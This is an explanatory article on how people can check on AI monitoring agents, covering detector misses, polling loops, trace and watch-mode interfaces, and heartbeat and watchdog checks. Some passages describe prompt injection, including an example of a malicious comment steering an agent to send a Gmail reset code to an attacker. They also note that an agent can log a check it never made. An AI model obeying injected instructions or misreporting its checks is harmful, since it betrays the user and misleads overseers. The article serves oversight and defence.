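# How a person can check on a monitoring agent: watch modes, inspection and tests of detectors

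## What a monitoring agent does and why its silence is hard to interpret

A monitoring agent is an AI system that waits for a stated event on a person's behalf and sends a message, or takes some other action, when the event happens. For example, someone who wants to see a band can tell an agent to watch the venue's website and report when tickets go on sale. If no message arrives, the tickets may not be on sale yet, or the sale may have opened while the agent was stuck on a login page. The person sees the same silence in both cases, so they need a way to check on the agent to tell them apart.

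Requests of this kind have become an ordinary consumer feature. Search Engine Journal's *When A Search Query Becomes A Standing Instruction* traces them to Google Alerts, which emails people new search results on a topic they choose, and to the scheduled tasks that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in January 2025. On September 28, 2026, Google began opening monitoring in AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine, to all users. A day later, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computer and browser. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes agents that run around the clock and look through blogs, news sites and social posts for changes. One of Google's sample prompts, quoted in The Next Web's *Google wants Search to work while you sleep*, was a request for updates on nearby cinema tickets. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out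 AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally*, the search engine also suggests monitoring tasks during a search. This makes it easy to start one and forget about it.

### Hits, misses and correct silence

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. A monitoring agent is also a detector, which is anything meant to signal when a target is present, such as a smoke alarm, a spam filter or a medical test. The target is what the person cares about, in this case the moment when anyone can buy a ticket at the ordinary price. The condition is what the agent has written down to look for, perhaps "the page lists tickets as available". The condition may be met when the target is absent, as on a page that offers only expensive hotel packages, or not met when the target is present, as on a page with only a "Book now" button.

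Any detector can produce four outcomes:

| | The detector signals | The detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The target occurred** | hit | miss |
| **The target did not occur** | false alarm | correct silence |

The miss rate is the share of target events that a detector misses, so a detector that catches nine in ten has a miss rate of 10%. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for monitoring agents, also counts a false alarm when an agent declares its watch finished before the event has happened.

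A person who receives a message can open the venue's page and see within a minute whether it was a hit or a false alarm. When no message arrives, they have no alert to check, and a miss looks the same as a correct silence.

### The monitoring loop

Even agents that can debug code have done badly at waiting. An agent normally makes progress by acting, but acting doesn't make a ticket sale start sooner. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, a post from October 2025, describes two ways agents failed at tasks such as watching an inbox or a price for several days. Some gave up after a few attempts. Others checked so often that they used up the context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can take in at once.

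Microsoft's remedy, SentinelStep, wraps the agent in a loop with three blanks:

every [polling interval] do [actions] until [condition]

Polling means checking at intervals. For the concert, the filled-in loop might read "every 30 minutes, open the venue's page and find the ticket status, until general-sale tickets are available." SentinelStep runs inside Magentic-UI, a research prototype in which a person and a team of agents plan and carry out tasks together. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had presented the prototype in *Magentic-UI* in July 2025. When the user types a request, Magentic-UI drafts a plan with the three blanks already filled, and the user can accept or change it. At each check, an agent suited to the job, such as one that browses the web or runs code, carries out the actions. A coordinating component called the orchestrator then decides whether the result satisfies the condition.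 If so, it moves on to the next step of the plan, such as writing to the user. Otherwise, it sets a time for the next check and resets the agent.

SentinelStep estimates an initial polling interval from the type of task, since an inbox and a company's quarterly earnings need checking at different rates. It then adjusts the interval based on what the checks find. Frequent checks cost money, because the language model has to process the page every time, and infrequent ones delay the message. If checks come every T minutes and the sale opens at a random moment, the next check comes T/2 minutes later on average and T minutes later at worst.

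An agent that is working correctly can still miss a brief event. If it checks every T minutes, an event that lasts d minutes, with d shorter than T, falls entirely between two checks with probability 1 − d/T. Recurring tasks in ChatGPT run at most once an hour, or once a day for free users, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. An agent that checks hourly would therefore have a two-in-three chance of missing a presale that sells out in twenty minutes, unless the page still showed some trace of it afterwards. Polling is unnecessary where the source itself can trigger the agent, as Gmail, Slack and GitHub can for some ChatGPT tasks, but a concert venue's website seldom offers that.

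The reset after each check keeps the context window from overflowing. Without it, an agent that reads a 5,000-token page every ten minutes would add 720,000 tokens to its record each day and about five million each week (tokens are the word fragments in which a model processes text). SentinelStep saves the agent's state after the first check and starts every later check from that copy, so the record is about as long on the sixth day as in the first hour. The copy should still hold the first reading, which is needed for conditions that refer to a starting point, such as a price 10% below today's. However, if the band plays two nights and the first check ended on the page for the wrong one, every later check may well start from that page.

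Microsoft Research tested SentinelStep on a preview of SentinelBench with 28 scenarios on synthetic websites. Real events were of little use because they can't be repeated. For example, a GitHub project gets its 10,000th star only once. On tasks of thirty seconds or one minute, success rates were high with or without SentinelStep. On one-hour tasks, SentinelStep raised the agent's success rate from 5.6% to 33.3%, and on two-hour tasks, from 5.6% to 38.9%.

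That is a large gain, but the agent still fails at roughly two out of three hour-long watches. The sample also looks small, since the numbers match one, six and seven successes out of eighteen. If those are the actual counts, the apparent improvement from one hour to two comes from a single task. The test is now a year old, and Maldaner and colleagues report higher success rates for the finished benchmark, though on different and mostly shorter tasks.

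### Six explanations of silence

A week has passed and the person waiting for concert tickets has heard nothing. Any of these would account for it:

1. Nothing happened. The tickets are not on sale and the agent is right to stay silent. In ChatGPT a scheduled task can run, use up part of the user's allowance and post no update, so a lack of messages is normal for a healthy task.

2. The agent stopped. Software crashes, but OpenAI lists more mundane causes. ChatGPT may pause a task because it has been inactive, because it needs the user's approval for some action, or because the user archived or deleted the chat that belongs to it. Someone who tidies up old conversations can switch off a watch that way. It is also possible that the agent never started: OpenAI's help pages for dots, which Search Engine Journal quotes, warn that connecting a source such as Slack does not by itself create a monitoring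 task.

3. The agent checks the wrong condition. The person meant tickets for the concert in their own city, and the agent is waiting for the band to announce a tour.

4. The agent looks in the wrong place, or at stale data. The sale may run through a ticket agency while the agent reads the venue's page, or the agent may be reading an old stored copy. Some websites block cloud browsers altogether. In Slack, the user has to add ChatGPT to each channel that a task should watch, and it is easy to forget one.

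5. The agent saw the event and misjudged it. The page read "limited availability, join the queue", and the model decided that this did not count as on sale.

6. The alert got lost. The agent did its job and sent a notification, but the person's browser or phone was blocking notifications, or the email landed in a spam folder.

These faults differ in how long they last. A single misjudgement does little harm while the tickets stay on sale, because the next check gives the agent another chance. A wrong condition or a stale copy of the page spoils every check in the same way, so further checks do not help. An agent with such a fault can appear to be working reliably for months.

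### What a silent week is worth as evidence

How much silence should change a person's confidence depends on how likely the event was. For the concert, suppose that before the week begins there is a 90% chance that the agent works, meaning that it is running and looking for the right thing, and a 50% chance that the tickets go on sale during the week. A working agent catches 90% of events, a broken one catches none, and neither gives false alarms.

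A working agent stays silent if there is no sale, or if there is a sale and it misses it. The probability of that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A broken agent is silent whatever happens. The overall probability of a silent week is therefore

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.595

and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(agent works, given silence) = 0.495 / 0.595 = 83%

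P(sale missed, given silence) = (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.595 = 0.095 / 0.595 = 16%

The agent's silence lowers the chance that tickets have gone on sale from 50% to 16%, and it lowers confidence in the agent from 90% to 83%. For someone who badly wants to go, a 16% chance that the sale has already opened is probably reason enough to check the website.

The 16% depends heavily on how good the agent is. If p is the probability of the event and h is the overall chance that the agent catches it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in this example), the probability of a missed event after silence is p(1 − h) / (1 − ph). With h at 38.9%, SentinelStep's success rate on two-hour tasks, the result is 38%. With h at 5.6%, the rate without SentinelStep, it is 49%, barely below the 50% chance of the event that the person started with. Success on a benchmark is only a rough stand-in for h, since some of the failures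 may have been false alarms, but the comparison shows how quickly silence becomes less informative as the detector gets worse.

Suppose the concert is instead a reunion show by a band that split up long ago, and the chance of tickets going on sale this week is 1%. A working agent then stays silent with probability 99.1%, almost the same as the 100% for a broken agent. After a silent week, the probability that the agent works is 89.9%, down from 90%, and the probability of a missed sale is about 0.2%.

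That second figure is low because there was probably no reunion show to miss, so it isn't good news about the agent. If tickets do go on sale the following week, the chance that the agent reports them is 0.899 × 0.9, or 81%, the same to the nearest percent as on the first day. Even fifty-two silent weeks lower the probability that the agent works only to 85%, assuming that the chance of tickets going on sale stays at 1% every week, independently of the other weeks, and that the agent either works all year or is broken all year. If the event had an even chance of happening every week, four silent weeks would lower that probability to 45%.

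Only a hit would confirm that the agent works, and with a 1% event the chance of at least one hit in the year is about 34%. Ordinary use therefore leaves a detector of rare targets almost untested. People often want detectors most for these targets, because nobody is willing to sit and watch for them.

A person who does not want to wait for a hit can look at the agent. With the same numbers, if the look established for certain that the agent works, the probability of a missed sale after the silent week would fall from 16% to 9% (0.045 / 0.495). The remaining 9% would come from sales that a working agent fails to catch. If the look showed that the agent was broken, the probability would rise to 50%, the same as if nobody had been watching.

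In the calculation, "works" meant two things, and a person checking on the agent has to establish both. The first is that the agent is running, along with every step between its check and the alert on the user's phone. A heartbeat, a signal that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running, can help establish this. The second is that the agent is looking for the right thing in a place where it would appear. An agent that opens a web page every half hour but reads the ticket status for the wrong night meets only the first condition.

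## Ways of letting a person see what an agent is doing

If an agent is reading the ticket status for the wrong night, its user can easily correct it after seeing the page it is reading. Companies and researchers have built several ways to show users that page or the steps that led to it. They built most of these for agents that take actions, such as filling a shopping basket, and some don't work well for agents that mostly wait.

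### Six designs

A live view shows the agent's browser or screen as it works. A trace is the stored record of the agent's steps, reasoning text and screenshots, which the user can scroll through during the run or afterwards. A peek is a brief look at a running agent, which the user can take at any time without interrupting it. The user might peek at the live view or at the newest lines of the trace.

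In watch mode, the agent works only while the user is watching. When single actions need approval, the agent stops before a particular step, such as sending an email, and the user allows or refuses it. In a takeover, the user takes control of the agent's browser or computer.

| Design | Who starts the look | Does the agent wait? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | The user | No | The agent's current screen |
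| Trace | The user | No | Past steps, reasoning text, screenshots |
| Peek | The user | No | The current screen or the latest steps |
| Watch mode | The system, on certain sites | Yes, whenever the user stops watching | The agent's current screen |
| Approval | The agent, before certain actions | Yes, until the user answers | The proposed action |
| Takeover | The user, or the agent when it needs help | Yes, until the user hands back control | The page, which the user now operates |

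An agent sends an approval request when it is about to act. A monitoring agent that has missed the ticket sale it was watching for isn't about to act, so it sends no request and the user doesn't find out about the miss.

A live view has a different weakness, because a waiting agent's screen is usually still. If the agent checks every 30 minutes and each check takes one minute, a person who opens the live view at a random moment has a 1-in-30 chance of seeing it work. Otherwise they see an idle browser, which could look much the same if the agent had crashed. The trace still shows the last check, so it is often more useful to look at.

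### Records and accounts

A trace usually mixes records of what the agent did with the model's own accounts of its work. The software around the language model saves the records, which include screenshots, the commands that the agent ran, and sometimes a network log with the time and address of each page request. The model writes the accounts in its reasoning text, status lines and final summary, and it can get them wrong. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry describes a single display that covers both the agent's visible reasoning and its actions.

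In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison read a transcript of a browser task in which the AI model Claude wrote that it had switched to Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers. Willison didn't think he had set Playwright up. A record of the commands that ran could show whether Claude had used it.

The agent that misjudged the "join the queue" notice reports that tickets are not on sale, and the report alone gives the user no reason to doubt it. A screenshot shows what was on the page but not how the model interpreted it. A user who sees the two side by side can spot the misjudgement. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) warns that visible reasoning helps with oversight only as far as it matches the process that produced the agent's behaviour.

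An account can look like a record when both are in the same file. The line "14:00, page loaded" is a record if the browser software wrote it. If the model then adds "14:00, checked, no tickets", that line is an account, and the model could write it without having opened the page.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a typed command or a direct request to another program is often easier to audit than a click. A record of where the agent clicked means little without a picture of what was on the screen.

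Records of what an agent did can have gaps. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, kept its screenshots and browsing history with the conversation, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page explains. Deleting the chat also deleted the screenshots, so a user could lose the evidence of what the agent had done. The agent took no screenshots while the user had taken control, which protected passwords but left a gap in the record. Companies that used OpenAI's compliance logs could see the conversations, but not the agent's individual actions or reasoning.

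### From Operator to the cloud browser

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Operator ran a browser on a remote computer, looked at pages through screenshots, and clicked and typed as a person would. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how it involved the user:

- It asked the user to take over for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.
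- It asked for approval before significant actions, such as submitting an order or sending an email.
- It required close supervision, under the name "watch mode", on particularly sensitive sites such as email and financial services.

OpenAI trained Operator to decline some tasks, including banking transactions, and a separate model could pause a task if it detected suspicious behaviour.

In the May 2025 system card for a later version, o3 Operator, OpenAI listed watch mode as a safeguard against both ordinary mistakes and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey them.

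Feng and colleagues describe watch mode as partly a privacy measure and say that Operator stopped taking screenshots during it. OpenAI says the screenshots stopped during takeover instead. OpenAI's account is more plausible, since Operator relied on screenshots to see the screen and could hardly have kept working without them.

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool, deep research, to form ChatGPT agent. The new agent kept watch mode, and VentureBeat reported that this mode paused the agent when the user became inactive. Users could also schedule a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. If a repeat ran at night and opened a site that required watch mode, it would presumably have paused until someone was there to watch.

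Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, followed in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), its agent would pause on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI has also said that the agent paused if the user moved away from the sensitive tab.

The day after Atlas launched, Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, described trying watch mode on GitHub and an online banking site. Neither site seemed to trigger it, and the agent kept navigating after he switched to another application. OpenAI may not have classed those pages as sensitive, or Atlas may still have counted the tab as active because it was at the front of its own window. Even if watch mode had worked perfectly, it would have checked only whether the tab was active, which is a rough sign that a person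 is paying attention.

A user who did watch could follow the work closely. Atlas put a short label such as "Opening the first result" over the page, described the step in a side panel, and offered buttons to take control or stop. In Consumer Reports' test, the agent visibly worked through the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that users could also add their own approval checkpoints to the agent's instructions. However, Atlas did not add the pages the agent visited to the browsing history, the natural place to look for a record.

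Neither product is still available. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026. OpenAI now directs former users of ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work, its current product for longer tasks.

ChatGPT now uses two browsers for this work. One is built into the ChatGPT desktop app, where the user and ChatGPT can see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The other, a cloud browser, runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes the conversation or turns off their phone. *What Is the ChatGPT Browser and How Does It Work?* describes an optional panel beside the chat that shows the cloud browser live.

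OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* mentions no watch mode. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it visits a new website, but users can let it approve sites itself. It pauses when it needs information or a sign-in, and it asks for confirmation before hard-to-reverse actions, such as a payment. For tools that websites provide to ChatGPT, OpenAI adds a confirmation immediately before any sensitive information is sent, even on a site the user has already approved.

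The user can also ask for a link to take over the cloud browser. When the reviewer for MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* tried this in August 2026, it did not always work. Sometimes the browser prompted him to take over, but he couldn't because the interface had frozen or the login panel had failed to appear. Taking over worked better for him on an iPhone than on a Mac.

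OpenAI now appears to ask people to approve particular steps instead of requiring them to watch. This makes it practical to leave an agent monitoring a mailbox unattended, but a user who only answers approval requests has no reason to check on an agent that has silently failed.

### Magentic-UI and AgentGUI

Magentic-UI shows the user the agent's plan before the agent does anything. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes an editor in which the user can add, delete or rewrite steps before accepting the plan. In a monitoring task, the user can also correct the condition the agent will watch for.

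While the agent runs, Magentic-UI shows the plan and its progress on one side of the screen and the live browser on the other. It displays each action before taking it, along with what it has found on the page. The user can pause the agent, type a correction, or take control of the browser and later hand it back. The agent needs the user's approval before steps that seem irreversible, and the user can require approval for every step.

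Microsoft's researchers would prefer an agent that asks for help when it needs it to one that people must watch constantly. They tested this idea with Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and reading files, using a language model to simulate the user. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. With a simulated user that had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it, it completed 51.9% and asked for help in only 10%. With a simulated user that had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, it completed 42.6% and asked for help in 4.3%.

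A little human help may therefore improve results a lot, but these numbers probably overstate the benefit of help requests. This is because the simulated user also commented on the plans in advance, and the user with the extra information supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. In monitoring, help requests will also miss some errors, because an agent asks for help when it can tell that it is stuck, and it can't tell when it has confidently misread a ticket page.

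*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, July 2026) is for people who run several long tasks at once. It shows the agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Each desk offers four views of the trace: an activity feed, a timeline of where the time went, a log of each call to the model, and a console with the commands that ran. The activity feed visually separates the model's reasoning and other text from its tool requests and the responses, which makes it easier to tell the agent's account of its work from the record of what it did. In a small study, participants found facts in AgentGUI's traces faster than in a standard dashboard.

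Users can steer an agent in three ways. A typed message interrupts its current turn. An edit to the task description takes effect when that turn ends. Users can also switch models mid-task, for example to have a model on their own computer take over the monitoring. That could save money, but it also replaces the detector during the watch, and the new model may have a different miss rate.

AgentGUI can also check an agent's work automatically. Another language model, called the "manager", turns the task into verifiable criteria, gathers evidence from the transcript and the agent's files, and judges whether each criterion is met. It then either marks the task as solved or resumes the agent with a report on what is missing. The user can request this audit, or the manager can run it at set intervals while an agent is idle and its task is unsolved.

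Zhao and colleagues tested the audit on agents that had to search a made-up patient chart of 98 files and produce 15 documents. A script checked whether the documents existed. If the agent had not completed the task, a manager model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) audited the work, and the agent tried again. They did 50 runs with each size of agent.

| Agent's parameters | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
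|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The audits used no more than 1% of all tokens. However, the figures compare one attempt with two, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt alone. The large jump for the 4-billion model seems to have occurred because the model tended to save files to a location that the system rejected, and the audit detected that they were missing.

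A missed ticket sale is harder to audit than a missing file, because the agent leaves no files to count whether or not it misses a sale. The manager would have to look at the saved copy of the venue's page or open the page itself.

### What a waiting agent could show

It would help a person checking on a waiting agent to see when it last checked, when it will check next, what condition it is using, and which source it reads. OpenAI provided a schedules page where users could review, edit, pause or delete ChatGPT agent's recurring tasks. Such a page confirms that a task exists and when it should run, but only a record of the check itself can show that the last check succeeded. The conversation may not contain that record, because a scheduled task in ChatGPT can run without posting anything.

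OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may soon keep something closer to the full list. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), one person's reading of OpenAI's source code, describes a mode in testing in which Codex writes itself a note before it waits. In the example, Codex has repaired a software test and must wait for a server to run all the project's tests. The note contains the goal (confirm that the repair holds), the current state (the run has just started) and the completion criterion (every check passes).

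A user who could read that note could compare the condition with what they meant. The note is good evidence of what the agent is waiting for, but since it is only an account, it is poor evidence that the agent has checked. The software that ran the last check should supply its time, the address of the page and a screenshot. If the agent's verdict appeared next to that screenshot, the user could also catch a page that the agent had misjudged.

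### The argument over compulsory watching

OpenAI's case for watch mode has not appeared as a formal argument, but it seems to rest on five premises:

1. An agent that is signed in to someone's accounts can do serious harm. OpenAI's own example is an agent that is planning a dinner and reads a malicious comment, which directs it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's website.
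2. No technical defence will catch every such attack. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".
3. Approval requests leave a gap, because the agent has to recognise that a step needs approval, and hidden instructions may mislead it about that too.
4. A person who is watching will see the wrong step and stop it in time.
5. People won't watch reliably unless the software makes them.

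If all five hold, an agent on a sensitive site should work only while its user is watching.

The first two premises are hard to dispute and the third is plausible, but the fourth is much weaker. Feng and colleagues warn that users may become complacent or distracted. They compare watch mode with Tesla's driver-assistance system, where a driver can keep their hands on the wheel and still not pay attention. Willison makes a similar comparison, and also thinks it's unfair to leave security decisions to ordinary users.

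In its safety guidance for Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, Anthropic asks people to stay alert and to stop the task if Claude opens unexpected websites. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* describes the user's watchfulness as the main defence for both Claude in Chrome and Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

The main objection to requiring people to watch an agent is that it cancels the benefit of delegating. Futurism noted that Operator's users might have to watch it work slowly through a task. Willison, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, found agent mode "like watching a first-time computer user painstakingly learn to use a mouse". Zhao and colleagues concede that even reading a trace afterwards partly defeats the purpose of handing over the work.

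The size of the loss depends on how long the agent takes. Suppose a task takes a person H minutes by hand and takes the agent A minutes, and that writing the request takes R minutes. If the user has to watch for a share s of the agent's working time, delegating saves them time only when

R + sA < H

If a task takes five minutes by hand, or one minute to request from an agent and fifteen for the agent to complete, a user who watches the whole run spends sixteen minutes, eleven more than doing the task themselves. Delegating saves the user time only if they have to watch for less than four minutes, about 27% of the run.

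Defenders of watch mode can reply that OpenAI confined it to sensitive sites, which makes s small for many tasks. An agent that compares thirty hotels and then pays for one might need watching only at the end. An agent that monitors a venue's public web page might never need watching, particularly in the logged-out mode that Atlas offered, where the agent could not access the user's accounts without the user's approval.

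The reply fails for an agent that monitors a mailbox, because the whole task takes place on a sensitive site. An agent that checks an inbox every 30 minutes makes 336 checks in a week. At one minute each, the user would spend 5.6 hours watching, which is longer than it would take them to read the email themselves. They would also have to be there every half hour, day and night.

Confining watch mode to sensitive sites also requires a second detector to recognise those sites. If it misses one, the agent works there unwatched, as may have happened in Willison's test. Too many false alarms interrupt ordinary work, and people tire of them. Feng and colleagues see no easy way to set the detector so that it avoids both problems.

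For most monitoring, limiting what the agent can do seems better than making someone watch it. An agent that can read an inbox but cannot send, delete or buy anything has fewer ways to do harm, even if an attacker's email fools it. Limiting the agent this way doesn't make it less likely to miss something, so the user also needs records they can inspect when they choose.

### Interfaces as a target for regulation

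Feng and colleagues propose that governments regulate what an agent's interface must offer. They examined 22 publicly available systems that carry out tasks in several steps and can call tools or take actions. From these they drew six patterns:

- visible reasoning, plans and actions
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over from it
- watch mode
- rules that users write themselves
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
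- a display of the agent's sandbox (the closed-off environment in which it works) and of whether that sandbox is still intact

Feng and colleagues cite as a precedent the unsubscribe button that several countries require in marketing emails. A rule that requires a visible control can also force changes to the underlying system, because a stop button satisfies the rule only if the system can stop the agent. They suggest starting with the features that companies have the least reason to add on their own. For instance, many developers already show an agent's reasoning, but few report the state of the sandbox. Companies might also have little reason to add a list of failed checks, since it makes a product look worse. The survey describes what the interfaces contain but does not measure whether they help people catch errors, so it gives regulators a list of candidate features more than evidence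 that any one of them works.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but there is no general requirement to watch the system constantly. The high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants, so an agent that waits for concert tickets would almost certainly fall outside it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

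## Checking that the agent is still running

A monitoring agent's program may be open although it no longer checks anything, or it may check every half hour but read an old copy of the page. A status line that reads "active" could be correct in both cases. It therefore helps to divide "running" into levels and ask which of them a given sign of activity confirms.

### Five levels of running

The table shows the levels for an agent that checks a venue's website every 30 minutes. Each level can fail while the ones above it in the table still hold.

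| Level | What it means | A fault at this level |
|---|---|---|
| The process exists | The agent's program is in the computer's memory | The program crashes |
| The loop turns | A new check starts every 30 minutes | The program hangs on a page that never finishes loading |
| The data are fresh | The agent receives the page as it is now | The agent receives a stored copy of last week's page |
| The agent reaches a verdict | It compares the page with the condition and records an answer | The call to the language model fails, and the loop carries on without an answer |
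| An alert would arrive | A message from the agent would reach the user | The user's phone blocks notifications |

Even checking that the agent's process exists is easy to get wrong. Prompt Runner SDK's *PromptRunner.Watch* documents a tool that prints a status line every 15 minutes during long unattended agent runs. An earlier version searched the computer's list of running commands for the agent's name. The supervising program's own command could also contain that name, so the tool could match that command and keep reporting a healthy run after the agent had died. Another early version misread one of two log formats and always gave the time since the last activity as zero, which also made a dead run look active.

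The current version identifies the process by its number and, on Linux, its start time. It also prints how many minutes ago a relevant file last changed, as evidence about the loop. The tool leaves the judgement to the reader and doesn't search for known error messages, because such a search catches only the failures that someone predicted. When any other failure occurs, Prompt Runner SDK warns, the search's silence is "indistinguishable from health".

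### Logged out or idle

Suppose the venue shows its sale dates only to members, and the agent's login expires. Every 30 minutes the agent refreshes the page and gets a login form. The process still exists and its loop keeps running. The data seem fresh because the website sends the form again each time. The agent finds no tickets on the form and records "not on sale", and its test messages reach the user's phone. The agent appears to be working at every level, but it will miss the sale.

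The fault is in the data, which are fresh only if they are a current reading of the right source. A recent download time isn't enough to show that. The agent's software should look for something that only the right page contains, such as the member's name or the list of concerts. If it is missing, the software should record "could not check" instead of "not on sale".

The example also shows that an agent can pass a higher level without passing the ones below it, because this agent reached a verdict from useless data. A recorded verdict is good evidence that the data were usable only if the software blocks verdicts when the data are bad.

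An agent can also go idle after checking the page a few times and writing "I'll let you know when tickets go on sale". The process still exists and the conversation looks normal, but no further check will start.

This can happen because of how agent software decides that a run is over. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined the source code of five runtimes, the software that calls the model and carries out its requests. Pydantic AI, for example, decides whether to end the run or call the model again by checking the model's reply for a tool request. A reply that only promises to keep watching contains no tool request, so it could end the watch. Pipecat, a framework for voice agents, does not call the model again after a tool returns an empty result, so a watch that relies on such a tool might end at the first check that finds no new messages.

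The coding agent OpenHands limits each run to 500 steps. If a half-hourly check took four steps and the whole watch were a single run, the agent would reach that limit in about two and a half days.

A quiet agent may have stopped, or it may be waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured 35,037 sessions of coding agents in everyday use. In the median session, the model or its tools ran for 20% of the time. The rest was waiting, for instance for a person's approval, and some pauses lasted overnight. A better sign than silence is whether the software has scheduled the next check. If it has, for example for 14:30, the agent is waiting, and otherwise it has stopped.

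### Heartbeats, watchdog timers and always-firing alerts

A heartbeat is a regular signal from a program to an observer, which raises the alarm when the signals stop. This works well for crashes because a crashed program doesn't have to report anything. Whether a heartbeat detects other failures depends on which part of the program sends it. A background routine may keep sending one every minute while the main loop hangs. If the program sends a heartbeat only after a check has reached the right page and produced a verdict, the heartbeat tests every level except the alert.

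*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for status reports, separates liveness (the process is running) from progress (the work is advancing). An agent that uses the protocol's stall check includes a counter in every heartbeat and increases it after each completed step, such as a model or tool call. If the agent has active work and the counter does not increase for longer than a set time, the server marks the agent as stalled.

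The protocol exempts tasks that wait by design, such as those that need a person's approval. A monitoring agent spends most of its time waiting, so exempting the whole watch would switch off the stall alarm. It would be better to count each check as a step and set the alarm's time limit above the polling interval. For an agent that checks every half hour, a 70-minute limit would allow one failed check. However, the step count would keep rising if the agent kept refreshing a logged-out page, unless the software counted only successful checks.

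In agent software, "heartbeat" can also mean a prompt that interrupts an agent to get it to reflect or change direction, as in *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents search for better solutions to a problem. A product that advertises heartbeats may therefore provide no signal that the agent is still running.

A watchdog timer responds to a stall without waiting for a person. It counts down from, for example, 70 minutes, and the agent's software resets it after every successful check. If the count reaches zero, the timer restarts the agent. A restart may fix a hung browser, but it won't renew an expired login. It can also erase the starting price in a price watch, so the software should save that price separately. Repeated restarts should trigger a message to the user, because they can otherwise hide the fact that every check is failing.

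The software that raises the alarm should not depend on the agent. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes Pupavision, an instrument that combines a camera with an AI agent to follow fruit flies as they develop. During one 26-day run in June 2026, the agent was logged out for 11 days, but separate software kept taking pictures.

Pupavision's developers had learned from an earlier failure to separate the two. The camera program used to get its pictures from a live-stream service. When that service stopped during unrelated work on a dashboard, nothing restarted the recording, and they lost 51 hours of footage before anyone noticed. They then added a check for stalls and an external heartbeat, which is a scheduled message that the camera is still operating. If the message doesn't arrive, the researcher knows something has broken.

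Engineers use an alert that is always on to test whether alerts get through. This checks something that a stall check and a watchdog timer don't, which is whether an alert about the tickets would reach the user. The monitoring program Prometheus passes its alerts to another program, Alertmanager, which notifies people. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* describes an alert that fires constantly and should reach a receiver outside the system. If it stops arriving, perhaps because of bad credentials, a wrong address or a firewall, the outside service raises the alarm. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* recommends this "dead man's switch" as a last resort for faults that a system can't report itself, such as the loss of an organisation's whole internet connection.

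A constant alert can show that an agent has stopped only if an outside service detects when the alert disappears. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* documents a constant alert that the database company ships with its software. To avoid noise, Yellowbrick sends it to a null receiver, which produces no notifications. Unless a customer connects the alert to an outside service, presumably nobody would get a notification if it stopped.

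For the concert, the equivalent is a daily message such as "Still watching. Last good check 14:00, not on sale." It should use the same channel as the real alert, because receiving an email doesn't show that phone notifications work. The user may not notice that a routine message is missing, so a separate service could wait for it and send a text if it is late.

### Why a crashed agent can look like a slow one

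When a heartbeat is late, the observer must decide whether the process has crashed or is only slow. Chandra and Toueg (1996) gave the standard theory of this problem in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*. In their model, processes exchange messages and may crash. Each process has a failure detector, which lists the other processes it suspects have crashed and may later remove them from the list.

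They defined two properties, each with a strong and a weak form:

- Completeness concerns the processes that crash. Under strong completeness, every working process eventually suspects every crashed one, permanently. Under weak completeness, at least one working process does.
- Accuracy concerns the processes that work. Under strong accuracy, no detector suspects a process before it crashes. Under weak accuracy, there is at least one working process that no detector ever suspects.

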